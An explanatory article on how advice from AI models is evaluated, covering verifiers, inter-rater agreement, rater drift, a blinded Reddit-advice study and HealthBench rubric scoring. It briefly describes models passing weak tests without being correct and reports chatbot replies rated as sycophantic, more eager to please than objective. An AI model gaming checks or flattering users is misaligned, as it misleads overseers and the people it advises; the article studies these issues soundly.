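# Measuring the quality of open-ended advice: human ratings, exposure effects and rater drift

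## Why advice cannot be checked like mathematics or code

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude what to do about jobs, illnesses, debts and marriages. The companies that build these assistants, and the researchers who study them, need some way of telling good advice from bad, and nearly every method they use rests on human judgment. People score the replies or choose between them, or a language model does so in their place after developers have trained or instructed it to imitate them. For many other tasks nobody's judgment is necessary. Compare three requests:

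- What is the integral of 2x cos(x²)?
- Write a function that tells me whether a given year is a leap year.
- Should I leave my job to care for my father?

### What a verifier does

Suppose the assistant answers the first request with sin(x²) + C. The derivative of sin(x²) is 2x cos(x²), so the answer is right, and a computer algebra program can confirm this without relying on anyone's opinion. For the second request, a tester runs the function on four years with known answers, and it fails if any result is wrong. 2024 is a leap year, 2023 is not, 2000 is, and 1900 is not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

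A *verifier* is a procedure of this sort, one that decides whether an answer is correct without anyone's opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: symbolic algebra and proof assistants (programs that check a formal proof) for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookup for factual questions, the final result for games. Developers also train models with them, a technique called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model answers, the verifier returns a reward, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. Simplified, the training maximises

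average of verify(y, y\*) − β × (distance from the original model)

where y is the model's answer, y\* is the reference answer, and β sets how strongly the method penalises the model for straying from where it started.

Verifiers can be weak. If the tests for a leap-year function include 2024, 2023 and 2000 but not 1900, they will pass a wrong program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats this as the only way the method fails, with the model finding answers that pass the check without being correct. But the tests are easy to fix by adding 1900, and nobody disputes that it belongs there.

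The question about the father has nothing that can serve as y\*. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) says that in such cases developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences and use its score. The paper instead proposes recasting open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check whether the model picked the option marked as better. Someone or something must still mark that option beforehand.

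Requests like the one about the father make up a noticeable share of what people bring to an assistant. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier found that in roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people asked what they themselves should do. Of those requests, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance. The count excludes requests for objective information, and because a model sorted the conversations, some may be in the wrong category. Anthropic acknowledges that what good guidance means, and how to measure it, remain open questions.

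### What stands in the way

The question about the father has several good answers. The person could resign, take unpaid leave, cut down to three days a week, or keep the job and pay a carer. Having several good answers doesn't by itself prevent checking. Thousands of different programs can correctly decide whether a year is a leap year, and all of them pass the same four tests, because the tests check for what every correct program has in common. But nobody has written down what all good answers about the father have in common, and thoughtful people would disagree about it.

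The right answer also depends on facts and values that the person has not mentioned, such as whether a sister lives nearby, whether there are savings, and whether the father wants his child in the house. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the missing facts matter. They put health and finance questions to three assistants and had a model judge (a language model that scores responses in place of a person) rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. The judge rated each reply once with no information about the asker and once with a profile of the asker. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote the profiles, which described askers with low, medium or high vulnerability. When the profile described a highly vulnerable person, the score for the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat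 unsafe"). For people in secure circumstances, the scores held steady or rose.

Adding personal details to the question did not close the gap. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts and collected new replies, scores for the most vulnerable group rose to almost 4, still about a point below what the judge gave when it did not see the full profile. The direction of the effect is harder to doubt than its exact size, since the team did not check its judge against human experts and the drop may partly reflect how one model reacts to a description of hardship. The profiles also held demographic facts such as income and debt, which would not reveal how a person weighs a career against a parent's last years.

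Advice is also hard to check because its effects can take years to appear. A test suite gives results in seconds, while a decision to stop work may look wise at first and prove ruinous two years later. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had just rated hundreds of chatbot replies about mental health. One pointed out that a reply telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. A rater scoring that reply can see that it is supportive but not whether it will delay treatment.

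Waiting would not be enough either, because nobody observes what would have happened under other advice. If the person resigns and is miserable a year later, staying might have been worse. The economist Steven Levitt got round this with an experiment that gives a fair idea of the effort required. In *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), he invited people who could not make up their minds to let a simulated coin toss on a website decide. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on the question "Should I quit my job?", and surveyed the participants two and six months later. Since chance alone decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike at the start, and a later difference in their happiness should come from the toss.

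Many people ignored the coin. On important decisions only about 56 percent did what it told them, where 50 percent would mean that it had no influence at all. Levitt therefore divided the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose the heads group ends up 0.1 points happier and 10 percentage points more likely to have made the change. The estimated effect of changing is then 0.1 / 0.10, or one point. For important decisions, Levitt found no statistically significant effect at two months and a large positive one at six. A researcher who had stopped at two months would have missed the later effect. However, fewer people answered the six-month survey (8,159, against 13,935 at two months), so the two samples don't contain exactly the same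 people. The journal version of *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) reports the six-month result again.

The participants were mostly young, male, well educated and fond of Levitt's popular books and podcasts. A more important limitation for judging advice is that the estimate is an average over people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. It does not show whether quitting was right for any one of the 2,186 participants. A similar trial of an AI assistant would have to assign advice at random and follow people for months, and it too would yield only averages. Chat logs provide less evidence than such a trial because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a transcript does not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

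Finally, raters do not have to live with the advice they rate. People choose differently for themselves than for others, and the direction of the difference varies between groups, so no single correction would turn what raters recommend into what they would choose for themselves. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked about an intensive cancer therapy with a 1 percent chance of benefit. Among healthy respondents, 10 percent would accept it for themselves and 21 percent would recommend it to a patient. Among physicians, 7 percent would accept it and 3 percent would recommend it.

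It is also unclear which of the two answers is the better advice. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* recounts earlier research in which doctors chose palliative care for themselves more often than for their patients. One explanation it offers is that doctors deciding for someone else face pressure from social norms, the workplace and the patient's family. If so, they choose more freely for themselves. But a friend's distance from the problem can also help, which is presumably why people ask for advice. Having the advice-seeker rate the advice removes this obstacle but not the others. It also encourages sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

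### The parts of advice that a lookup can settle

A reply about the father will usually contain some claims that can be verified, such as the maximum daily dose of his painkiller, the deadline for requesting family leave, or the notice period in a standard contract. A checker can verify these against a pharmacist's reference or the text of a statute, given the relevant facts (the dose may be different if the father's kidneys are failing). Errors in these claims can do serious damage, and Anthropic lists medication dosage among the high-stakes questions people ask Claude.

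Looking up a claim is also better than asking raters whether it seems right. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly even when scoring replies for correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence.

Still, a reply can get every fact right and recommend the wrong thing. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), an experiment with 285 people in the United States, illustrates what else a fact-check can miss. It used eight personal-finance scenarios that differed in stakes, in uncertainty and in how far a reader could verify the advice. Each scenario had three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning: one neutral and analytical, one structured like a professional's, and one that sounded like a member of an online forum. A fact-checker would have to give all three the same mark.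 If people trust one version more, or find that it fits the situation better, the difference comes from something other than the content they share, and only people can report it.

### How people rate advice

Without a verifier, evaluators turn to *raters*, people who score or compare responses. They may choose *expert raters* for their relevant experience, but the standard for expertise varies considerably. Jafari and colleagues used certified psychiatrists, while the professionals who wrote the profiles for Kempermann and colleagues reported their own experience in an online form.

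In a *blinded rating*, the rater does not know who or what wrote the response. Without blinding, a label such as "written by a doctor" may affect the score. Blinding can be partial. The three psychiatrists knew that a machine had written each reply, but not which of four models. One of them gave high marks on a criterion called boundaries only when the reply reminded the user that it came from a machine. The financial-advice experiment deliberately included source labels so that its designers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

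An *absolute rating* gives one response a score on a fixed scale. For example, a rater might give a reply that suggests unpaid leave 5 out of 7 for helpfulness. In a *comparative judgment*, the rater sees two or more replies to the same question and picks one or ranks them all. If a reply about hiring a carer also scored 5, the rater may still clearly prefer the one about unpaid leave when they see both together, a difference the scale missed. But a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred reply is good, since one of two terrible replies always wins. Some studies therefore use both methods. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants scored financial advice on ten seven-point items and later ranked three versions of the advice for a scenario they had not seen before. Researchers also have to judge which items to include. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that its researchers found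 no established, validated framework for everyday advice and had to write their own statements for raters to score.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, different raters judge the same response alike. Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who accept most replies will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Imagine that raters A and B each mark 100 replies as acceptable or not:

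| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The agreement to expect from luck follows from each rater's totals, by the method that *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out. Both would accept a reply by chance with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, and both would reject it with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which makes 0.60 in all. Then

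kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *A Test of Reliability*, a study of agreement between physicians' diagnoses, labels values from 0.21 to 0.39 "minimal". *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* cautions that kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If rater A accepted 85 of the 100 replies and rater B accepted 84, the same 75 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.05.

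For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Jafari and colleagues had their psychiatrists score 360 replies on eight criteria, using a *rubric* (a written list of criteria) after a 90-minute training session. For a single rater, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the criterion. Pooled over all criteria, it was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters and from measurement error. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports similarly low single-rater values for experts judging simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth.

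Averaging over more experts makes the resulting score more reproducible. With eight to ten experts per session, the Japanese study's reliability estimates for the averages rose to between 0.79 and 0.84 on the four better scales, though the study presents these as descriptive because not every expert rated every session. The standard formula for averaged ratings gives about 0.79 for ten psychiatrists who disagree as much as the three in the American study did. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless object to averaging, because the mean of incompatible clinical philosophies may match no clinician's actual view. That objection holds even when another large panel would reproduce the same average.

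Part of the disagreement was *severity*, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. If one rater gives three replies 6, 5 and 4 and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, they differ in severity but agree on the order. The psychiatrists' average scores over all criteria were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64 on a five-point scale. The strictest rater gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries because hardly any of them said outright that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. A steady difference in severity does little harm when the same people rate every assistant, but it badly distorts the comparison when the strict rater gets one company's replies and the lenient rater gets another's.

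Severity, as described so far, is constant. Raters can also change, and two kinds of change need separate names because they require different tests. An *exposure effect* is a change in a rater's preferences caused by the responses they have already seen. Suppose a rater reads twenty replies in a row that open with the same sentence of sympathy. On the twenty-first question, she picks the reply without that sentence, while a colleague who starts with that question picks the reply with it. To test for the effect, a researcher randomly assigns people to different earlier material and then gives them all the same final choice, which can take as little as one afternoon.

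*Rater drift* is a change over time in the standard a rater applies, so that the same response gets a different score later. Suppose a rater gives the reply about unpaid leave a 6 in March and, having forgotten it, a 4 in September. The cause might be fatigue, a new job, or six months of using better assistants, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Drift can leave preferences unchanged, because if every score falls by two points, the ranking stays the same. An exposure effect can change which reply wins without changing the average score. Exposure may also cause drift, if months of reading polished replies make a rater stricter, but showing that would require both randomly assigning what people read and having them rate the same replies again. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each reply only once, so their data cannot show whether the strictest of the three would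 have given those 332 replies a 2 again a month later.

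## Blinded advice-givers compare chatbot replies with top Reddit replies

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Harsh Kumar and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Harvard and Purdue took posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where more than two million members discuss habits and self-control and vote on each other's replies. People with advice-giving jobs judged two human replies and two chatbot replies to each post, without being told which were which, and preferred the chatbot replies.

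An earlier study reached a similar result with medical questions from another Reddit forum. Bryn Mawr College's *Study shows ChatGPT outperforms physicians giving medical advice* reports that a panel preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' answers 79 percent of the time. The newer study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. It therefore can't show which assistant gives the best advice today, but it does show what a careful blinded rating can measure and where it falls short.

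### How the rating worked

The team collected the top 1,000 posts tagged "Need Advice" from April 2022 to April 2024. Three researchers removed posts about crises or self-harm and posts without usable comments. This left 300 posts, from which the team drew 50 at random. In one, a 31-year-old man wrote that he had no job and no real friends, was in decent physical shape, and did not know how to fix his life.

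Each post came with four replies:

- the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes)
- the comment at the 90th percentile of scores in the same thread
- a reply by GPT-4o
- a reply by GPT-5

Both models received the same instructions to act as an empathetic mentor and write like a typical Reddit commenter, without bullet points or phrases such as "I hear you".

The team recruited 161 raters on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each rater worked through two posts. After reading a post, the rater saw its four replies one at a time, in random order and with the sources hidden, and scored each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on six statements:

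- The reply is likely to be effective.
- It is clear and deals with the problem thoroughly.
- It is supportive and respectful.
- It fits the person's own situation.
- It seems more concerned with pleasing the person than with giving objective guidance.
- The rater would ask this commenter for advice again.

The rater also suggested one change to each reply, then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit. At the end, the rater saw all eight replies again and marked any that seemed AI-written. Until then, nobody had told the raters that AI was involved.

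Each rater gave 48 scores, eight written suggestions and four rankings, took a median of about 21 minutes, and was paid $3. On average, about six people judged each reply. Every rater scored all four kinds of reply, so differences in how harshly they scored did little to distort the comparison.

### From rankings to a probability of superiority

A ranking of four replies contains six head-to-head results, since whatever stands first has beaten three others, whatever stands second has beaten two, and so on. The *probability of superiority* of a source is the share of these contests that it wins:

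probability of superiority = wins / (wins + losses)

Imagine a rater who orders the replies to two posts like this:

| | Place, post 1 | Place, post 2 | Wins out of 6 | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1st | 2nd | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 3rd | 1st | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.67 |
| Top comment | 2nd | 4th | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.33 |
| 90th-percentile comment | 4th | 3rd | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.17 |

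The team calculated these values for each of the 161 raters and averaged them. A value of 0.5 means a source wins as often as it loses.

The four values always average 0.5, however good or bad the replies are, because every win for one source is a loss for another. Each source's value also depends on the replies it is compared with. If GPT-4o beats each of the two Reddit comments 80 percent of the time and GPT-5 half the time, its probability of superiority is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.70. If two replies as good as GPT-4o's took the place of the Reddit comments, that figure would drop to 0.50, even though GPT-4o's reply had not changed.

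### What the raters preferred

Both chatbots' replies ranked above both Reddit comments. They also scored higher for effectiveness, clarity, support, fit and willingness to ask again, and the top comment scored higher than the 90th-percentile one. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every statement, which surprised the team because GPT-5 was stronger on general benchmarks.

A smaller check gives an idea of the size of the gap. The original posts were old enough that GPT-4o might have met some of them in training, so the team gathered 20 new posts in November 2025 and three of the paper's own authors rated the replies. These are the average scores out of 7:

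| Statement | Top comment | 90th percentile | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 4.07 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 3.70 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 4.37 | 6.57 |
| Fits the person's situation | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.92 |
| More pleasing than objective | 3.45 | 3.28 | 5.03 |
| Would ask again | 4.67 | 3.80 | 6.33 |

The three authors also ranked the replies, with 3 points for the best and 1 for the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top comment 1.88 and the other comment 1.40. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 turns these averages into probabilities of superiority of 0.86, 0.44 and 0.20. Rankings from three people who knew what the project was about are weak evidence on their own, but they make it less likely that the main result is explained by GPT-4o having memorised the threads.

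A high score on the fifth statement is bad. Kumar's team writes that raters found the chatbots better on every dimension, but GPT-4o's higher score on this statement means that raters found it more inclined to please. The team reports the same pattern in the main study. So people can recognise that a reply flatters and still prefer it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found a similar combination when participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human advisers. Their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice.

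The difference between the two chatbots is much less certain than their lead over Reddit. The team planned three comparisons between sources on each of six statements, or 18 tests, and called a result significant if it had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^18 = 0.60

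The true figure is lower because the six scores tend to rise and fall together. A strict correction would require a probability below 0.05 / 18, or about 0.003, for each test. The team did not apply one, arguing that it could hide consistent patterns and that the six statements were there to help explain the rankings. Skipping the correction is reasonable for a gap of more than a point on a seven-point scale, but not for a difference described as "slightly ahead".

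### Who the experts were

*When AI Gives Advice* calls its raters experts but concedes that they may not technically be. They qualified by reporting that they worked in human resources or as a teacher, careers coach, recruiter, therapist, counsellor, nutritionist, personal trainer or something similar, and nobody checked their licences. Most worked in education or healthcare.

This is a sensible group to ask about procrastination, since a personal trainer, for example, has probably watched many people fail to keep a routine. But a recruiter may have no more insight into it than the Reddit commenters, some of whom described how they had solved the problem themselves. The team did not compare the professions with one another or with ordinary readers, so we can't tell from the study whether experience affected the ratings.

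The raters were also not the people asking for help. The team thought the models did well in the rating studies at giving structured, coach-like guidance. But when the team separately surveyed 148 undergraduates about which kind of chatbot they would want for personal advice, only a minority put a goal-oriented "coach" first, and many preferred a warm "friend" or an ordinary commercial chatbot.

A few raters may also have had a chatbot's help with their comments. The team disabled copying and pasting, then ran ten samples of 40 written suggestions through an AI-text detector. The detector classified nine samples as human overall and gave the tenth an AI score of 80.5 percent, but such detectors make mistakes.

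### Why researchers hide the source

People often judge the same words differently when they believe a machine wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

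Source labels can also change how people rate human and AI advice. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked people to evaluate advice from ChatGPT and from humans on subjects such as travel, finance and relationships. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice higher for quality, effectiveness and authenticity, even on subjects where they had said beforehand that they would prefer a human adviser. Their preference for ChatGPT's advice shrank when they knew the source. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a similar effect with therapy transcripts that researchers had matched for length, topic and complexity. Readers rated the AI transcripts higher for empathy until they learned the source.

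Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports on a German experiment in which an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of a short nutrition text. However, only about 42 percent of the people who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source at all, so the experiment is a poor test of how readers would respond to a label they noticed.

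So Kumar's team had good reason to hide the sources if it wanted opinions about the text. But ChatGPT users know they are talking to a machine, so a blinded score does not predict how they will receive its advice. PsyPost's *New study finds ChatGPT gives better advice than professional columnists* describes an experiment in which participants preferred ChatGPT's answers when they didn't know the source, but still said they would rather take their own dilemmas to a human.

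### When the style gives the source away

Blinding works only if raters cannot guess which replies are AI-written, and in the r/getdisciplined study they often could. They marked both chatbots' replies as AI-written far more often than the human comments, and GPT-4o's replies more often than GPT-5's. They also marked about one in five human comments as AI-written.

The replies to the 31-year-old show why. The top comment was one lower-case sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor, since he was good at physical training and liked helping "ppl". GPT-4o, which had been told not to use bullet points, began with "Hey there!", praised him for reaching out, gave five numbered steps with bold headings, and finished with "Keep pushing forward!"

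As the team points out, the chatbots won despite being recognisable, but this doesn't show how much the recognition affected their scores. If suspecting a machine lowered a rater's score by half a point, for example, GPT-4o would have won by more had its style been less obvious. The bias could also run the other way, because most of the raters used chatbots at least occasionally and may have come to associate that style with useful answers.

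Asking raters at the end to guess which replies came from AI does not help much, because by then they knew that AI was involved and could compare all eight replies. A rater who picked out GPT-4o then may not have suspected it while scoring. Asking for a guess straight after each reply would have alerted raters to the possibility of AI in all the later ones. A separate group could do the guessing instead. Researchers could then see whether a model's most recognisable replies score higher or lower than its others, though those replies may also differ in quality.

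Findings conflict on whether supportive messages lose value when readers suspect, unprompted, that AI was involved. Spider's Web's *Zamiast "nie martw się* (2026) reports on five studies in which 1,233 people received comforting messages from humans or chatbots without being told which. Some correctly guessed that a message came from AI because it was longer and tidier, but it still made them feel better. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and supportive. The purpose of the message may explain the difference, since a breathing exercise works whoever suggests it, but "I know how you feel" depends on the sender knowing. If so, suspicion should do less harm to advice about habits than to advice about grief, but none of these studies tested that.

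### Length, format and instructions

The top comment to the 31-year-old has 22 words, and GPT-4o's reply has about 245. For a 22-year-old who asked how anyone finds time for everything, the top comment has 58 words and GPT-4o's reply about 137. One of the six statements asks whether a reply deals with the problem thoroughly, which is hard to do in 22 words. The team did not equalise length or format, so a higher rating could reflect better advice or just more of it.

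Some evidence suggests that length is not the whole explanation. PsyPost reports that after participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of professional columnists, the researchers repeated the experiment with ChatGPT's answers held to about the columnists' length and got the same result. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* adds that participants in that study could not reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. But the result may not carry over to Reddit replies, because columnists are paid writers with editors and Reddit commenters may be writing casually.

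Length also complicates the comparison between the two chatbots. The team ran GPT-5 on its "low" verbosity setting, which shortens answers, and GPT-4o without a verbosity setting. This difference could explain part of GPT-4o's small lead.

The instructions gave the models another advantage. They called for advice that was "supportive" and "tailored to each person's situation", and raters then scored each reply on both qualities. The Reddit commenters did not know that anyone would score them on either, and they were writing for a thread in which other people would fill in whatever they left out.

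This matters for the claim that the model has better ideas about what to do. It does not affect the weaker claim that a person would get a more satisfying answer from a chatbot than from the most popular Reddit comment, because the chatbot's long, orderly reply is part of what the person gets.

### Editing the replies

Kumar's team saw this problem and ran a second study to find out whether the advantage came from style or content. The team took 25 of the posts, each with its top comment and GPT-4o's reply. GPT-5 edited both texts in two ways, once by finding and filling gaps and once by following the "one thing to change" suggestions that raters had written in Study 1. A new group of 49 raters, chosen under the same eligibility rules, judged the four edited versions the same way the first group had judged the originals.

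The edited human comments scored much better than the unedited top comments had in Study 1. Editing GPT-4o's replies did little except make them seem less eager to please. The team concluded that light editing can make human advice competitive with a chatbot's.

The edits were substantial, though. The instructions for the first method asked for minimal changes and a length matching the original, but the comment about becoming a fitness instructor grew from 22 words to about 155. The edit added a search to run, a cheap first-aid course, a weekly check-in and a crisis line. The second method was supposed to keep the length within 15 percent, but the comment still came to about 125 words. Because the edits changed length, format and content together, higher scores cannot show which of these changes the raters liked.

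The two editing methods also had different rules. GPT-5 could add its own ideas in the first, while the second allowed only recommendations that the raters had requested. Raters mostly preferred the first, but this is weak evidence about the value of human expertise because the second method's instructions were more restrictive.

Comparing scores across the two studies is also risky, as the team warns. GPT-4o's replies appeared among weaker Reddit comments in Study 1, whereas all four replies in Study 2 were strong. A good reply can look better beside poor ones (a contrast effect), so GPT-4o's Study 1 score may be inflated, and an edited version could be better than the original without scoring higher. Having the 49 new raters also score the unedited replies would have provided a fair baseline.

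Even raters' guesses about AI authorship seem to depend on the other replies around them. GPT-5 edited every reply in Study 2, yet raters marked the versions based on GPT-4o's replies as AI-written only about a quarter of the time, and the versions based on human comments even less often. In Study 1, raters marked about a fifth of the genuine human comments as AI-written.

### "Best overall" and "best in the long run"

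The second ranking question changed the order of the replies. In Study 1, asking about long-run benefit widened the chatbots' lead over the Reddit comments. It also seemed to separate the two chatbots, which had been almost level on the first question:

| Question | GPT-4o against GPT-5 | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | Almost equal | −0.46 | 0.65 |
| Most beneficial in the long run | GPT-4o ahead | 1.78 | 0.08 |

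Here t is the average difference between the two models divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equal. Neither difference is statistically significant. In its discussion, the team still treats GPT-4o as the preferred model for the long run, but a p of 0.08 is too weak to support that.

To show that the wording made a difference, one has to test the change itself: for each rater, take GPT-4o's lead on the second question and subtract its lead on the first. The published figures allow a rough estimate. Assume that the two leads have the same standard error and that r is the correlation between them. Then

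t for the change = (1.78 + 0.46) / √(2 × (1 − r))

If raters' answers to the two questions were unrelated (r = 0), this gives 1.58, which is not significant, but if r is 0.5, it gives 2.24, which is significant. A substantial correlation is likely because the same people ranked the same four replies twice within a minute or so, but the published tests don't establish whether the result is significant.

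The order changed more visibly in Study 2. When raters ranked the replies by overall effectiveness, the human comment that GPT-5 had edited freely came first and the freely edited GPT-4o reply came second. When they ranked by long-run benefit, the two versions of GPT-4o's reply came first and second, and the freely edited human comment fell to third. The exact order may not replicate, because there were 49 raters and no significance tests for these rankings.

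If the effect is real, it matters in practice because developers train models on answers to questions like these. Asking raters which reply is best overall could reward different behaviour from asking which will help most in a year. The team therefore urges developers to be explicit about their target, for example whether they prioritise overall quality or good long-term results. However, the raters' answers about the long term were still opinions, given a few minutes after reading the replies, and did not measure how the advice turned out. Nobody found out, for example, whether the 31-year-old became a fitness instructor.

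## Health advice scored against criteria written by doctors

Kumar's raters gave their opinion of each reply after reading it. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, doctors gave their opinions beforehand by writing down what a good reply to each conversation should contain. Whenever a new model answers, a language model checks its reply against the doctors' list. No doctor takes part in the scoring, but doctors' opinions determine what is on the list and how much each item counts.

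### From criteria to a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The users include lay people and clinicians (*ClinAlign*, 2026). Each conversation ends with a question for the model to answer and has its own rubric. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid.

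OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Take an invented example. A woman writes that her father, who takes a blood thinner, fell yesterday and is confused this morning. Three models reply:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get him emergency care now | +10 | met | unmet | met |
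| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the head more likely | +5 | unmet | met | met |
| Asks about headache, vomiting or weakness | +3 | unmet | met | met |
| Uses short, plain sentences | +2 | met | met | unmet |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the confusion passes | −8 | unmet | met | unmet |
| Score | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

Reply B explains the danger clearly but loses nearly all its points because it tells her to wait. A rater who liked its manner might have scored it much higher. The table also shows why Reply A lost points, which a helpfulness rating of 4 out of 7 would not. A model's overall benchmark score is its average across the conversations, reported between 0 and 1.

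### How often doctors agree that a reply meets a criterion

OpenAI also had doctors mark replies themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 of the doctors. Usually two doctors judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

That leaves 77.5 percent agreement. Doctors marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two who did so at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6 percent of cases, so a rough kappa is

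(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This is well above chance and far from what one would want of a verifier.

OpenAI used macro F1 to compare GPT-4.1's grading with the doctors'. F1 for the verdict "met" is high if the grader's "met" marks are usually right and it finds most of the replies that doctors marked "met". Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "unmet", so a grader that always answered "met" would get only about 0.44 if doctors marked 77 percent of criteria as met. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, while the doctors' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. The model therefore agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another, which is a modest standard.

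Unlike the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, the doctors differed little in severity. The doctor's identity explains only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explains 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 percent as noise, but it must include real differences in whether replies meet a criterion. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of it comes from individual doctors being inconsistent.

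Missing information made disagreement more likely. Doctors disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent when the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. This fits the finding by Kempermann and colleagues that a reply's safety score depends on facts about the asker. But these categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the missing details were filled in. Disagreement was also above average, at 25.8 percent, on emergency referrals, where a checklist would seem most useful.

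All these figures come from 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. They don't show how well doctors, or GPT-4.1, would agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Those might be easier to apply, since "tells her to get him emergency care now" leaves less room for interpretation than "communicates appropriately". Agreement can be much higher on narrow questions. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers judged 300 chatbot answers to 60 standard questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes, and reached a kappa of 0.874 on safety. The researchers had fixed the criteria in advance and listed six elements from clinical guidelines for each question.

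### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose Reply C also told the woman to give her father aspirin for his headache. Aspirin could worsen bleeding, but no criterion in the rubric mentions aspirin, so the reply would still score 0.90.

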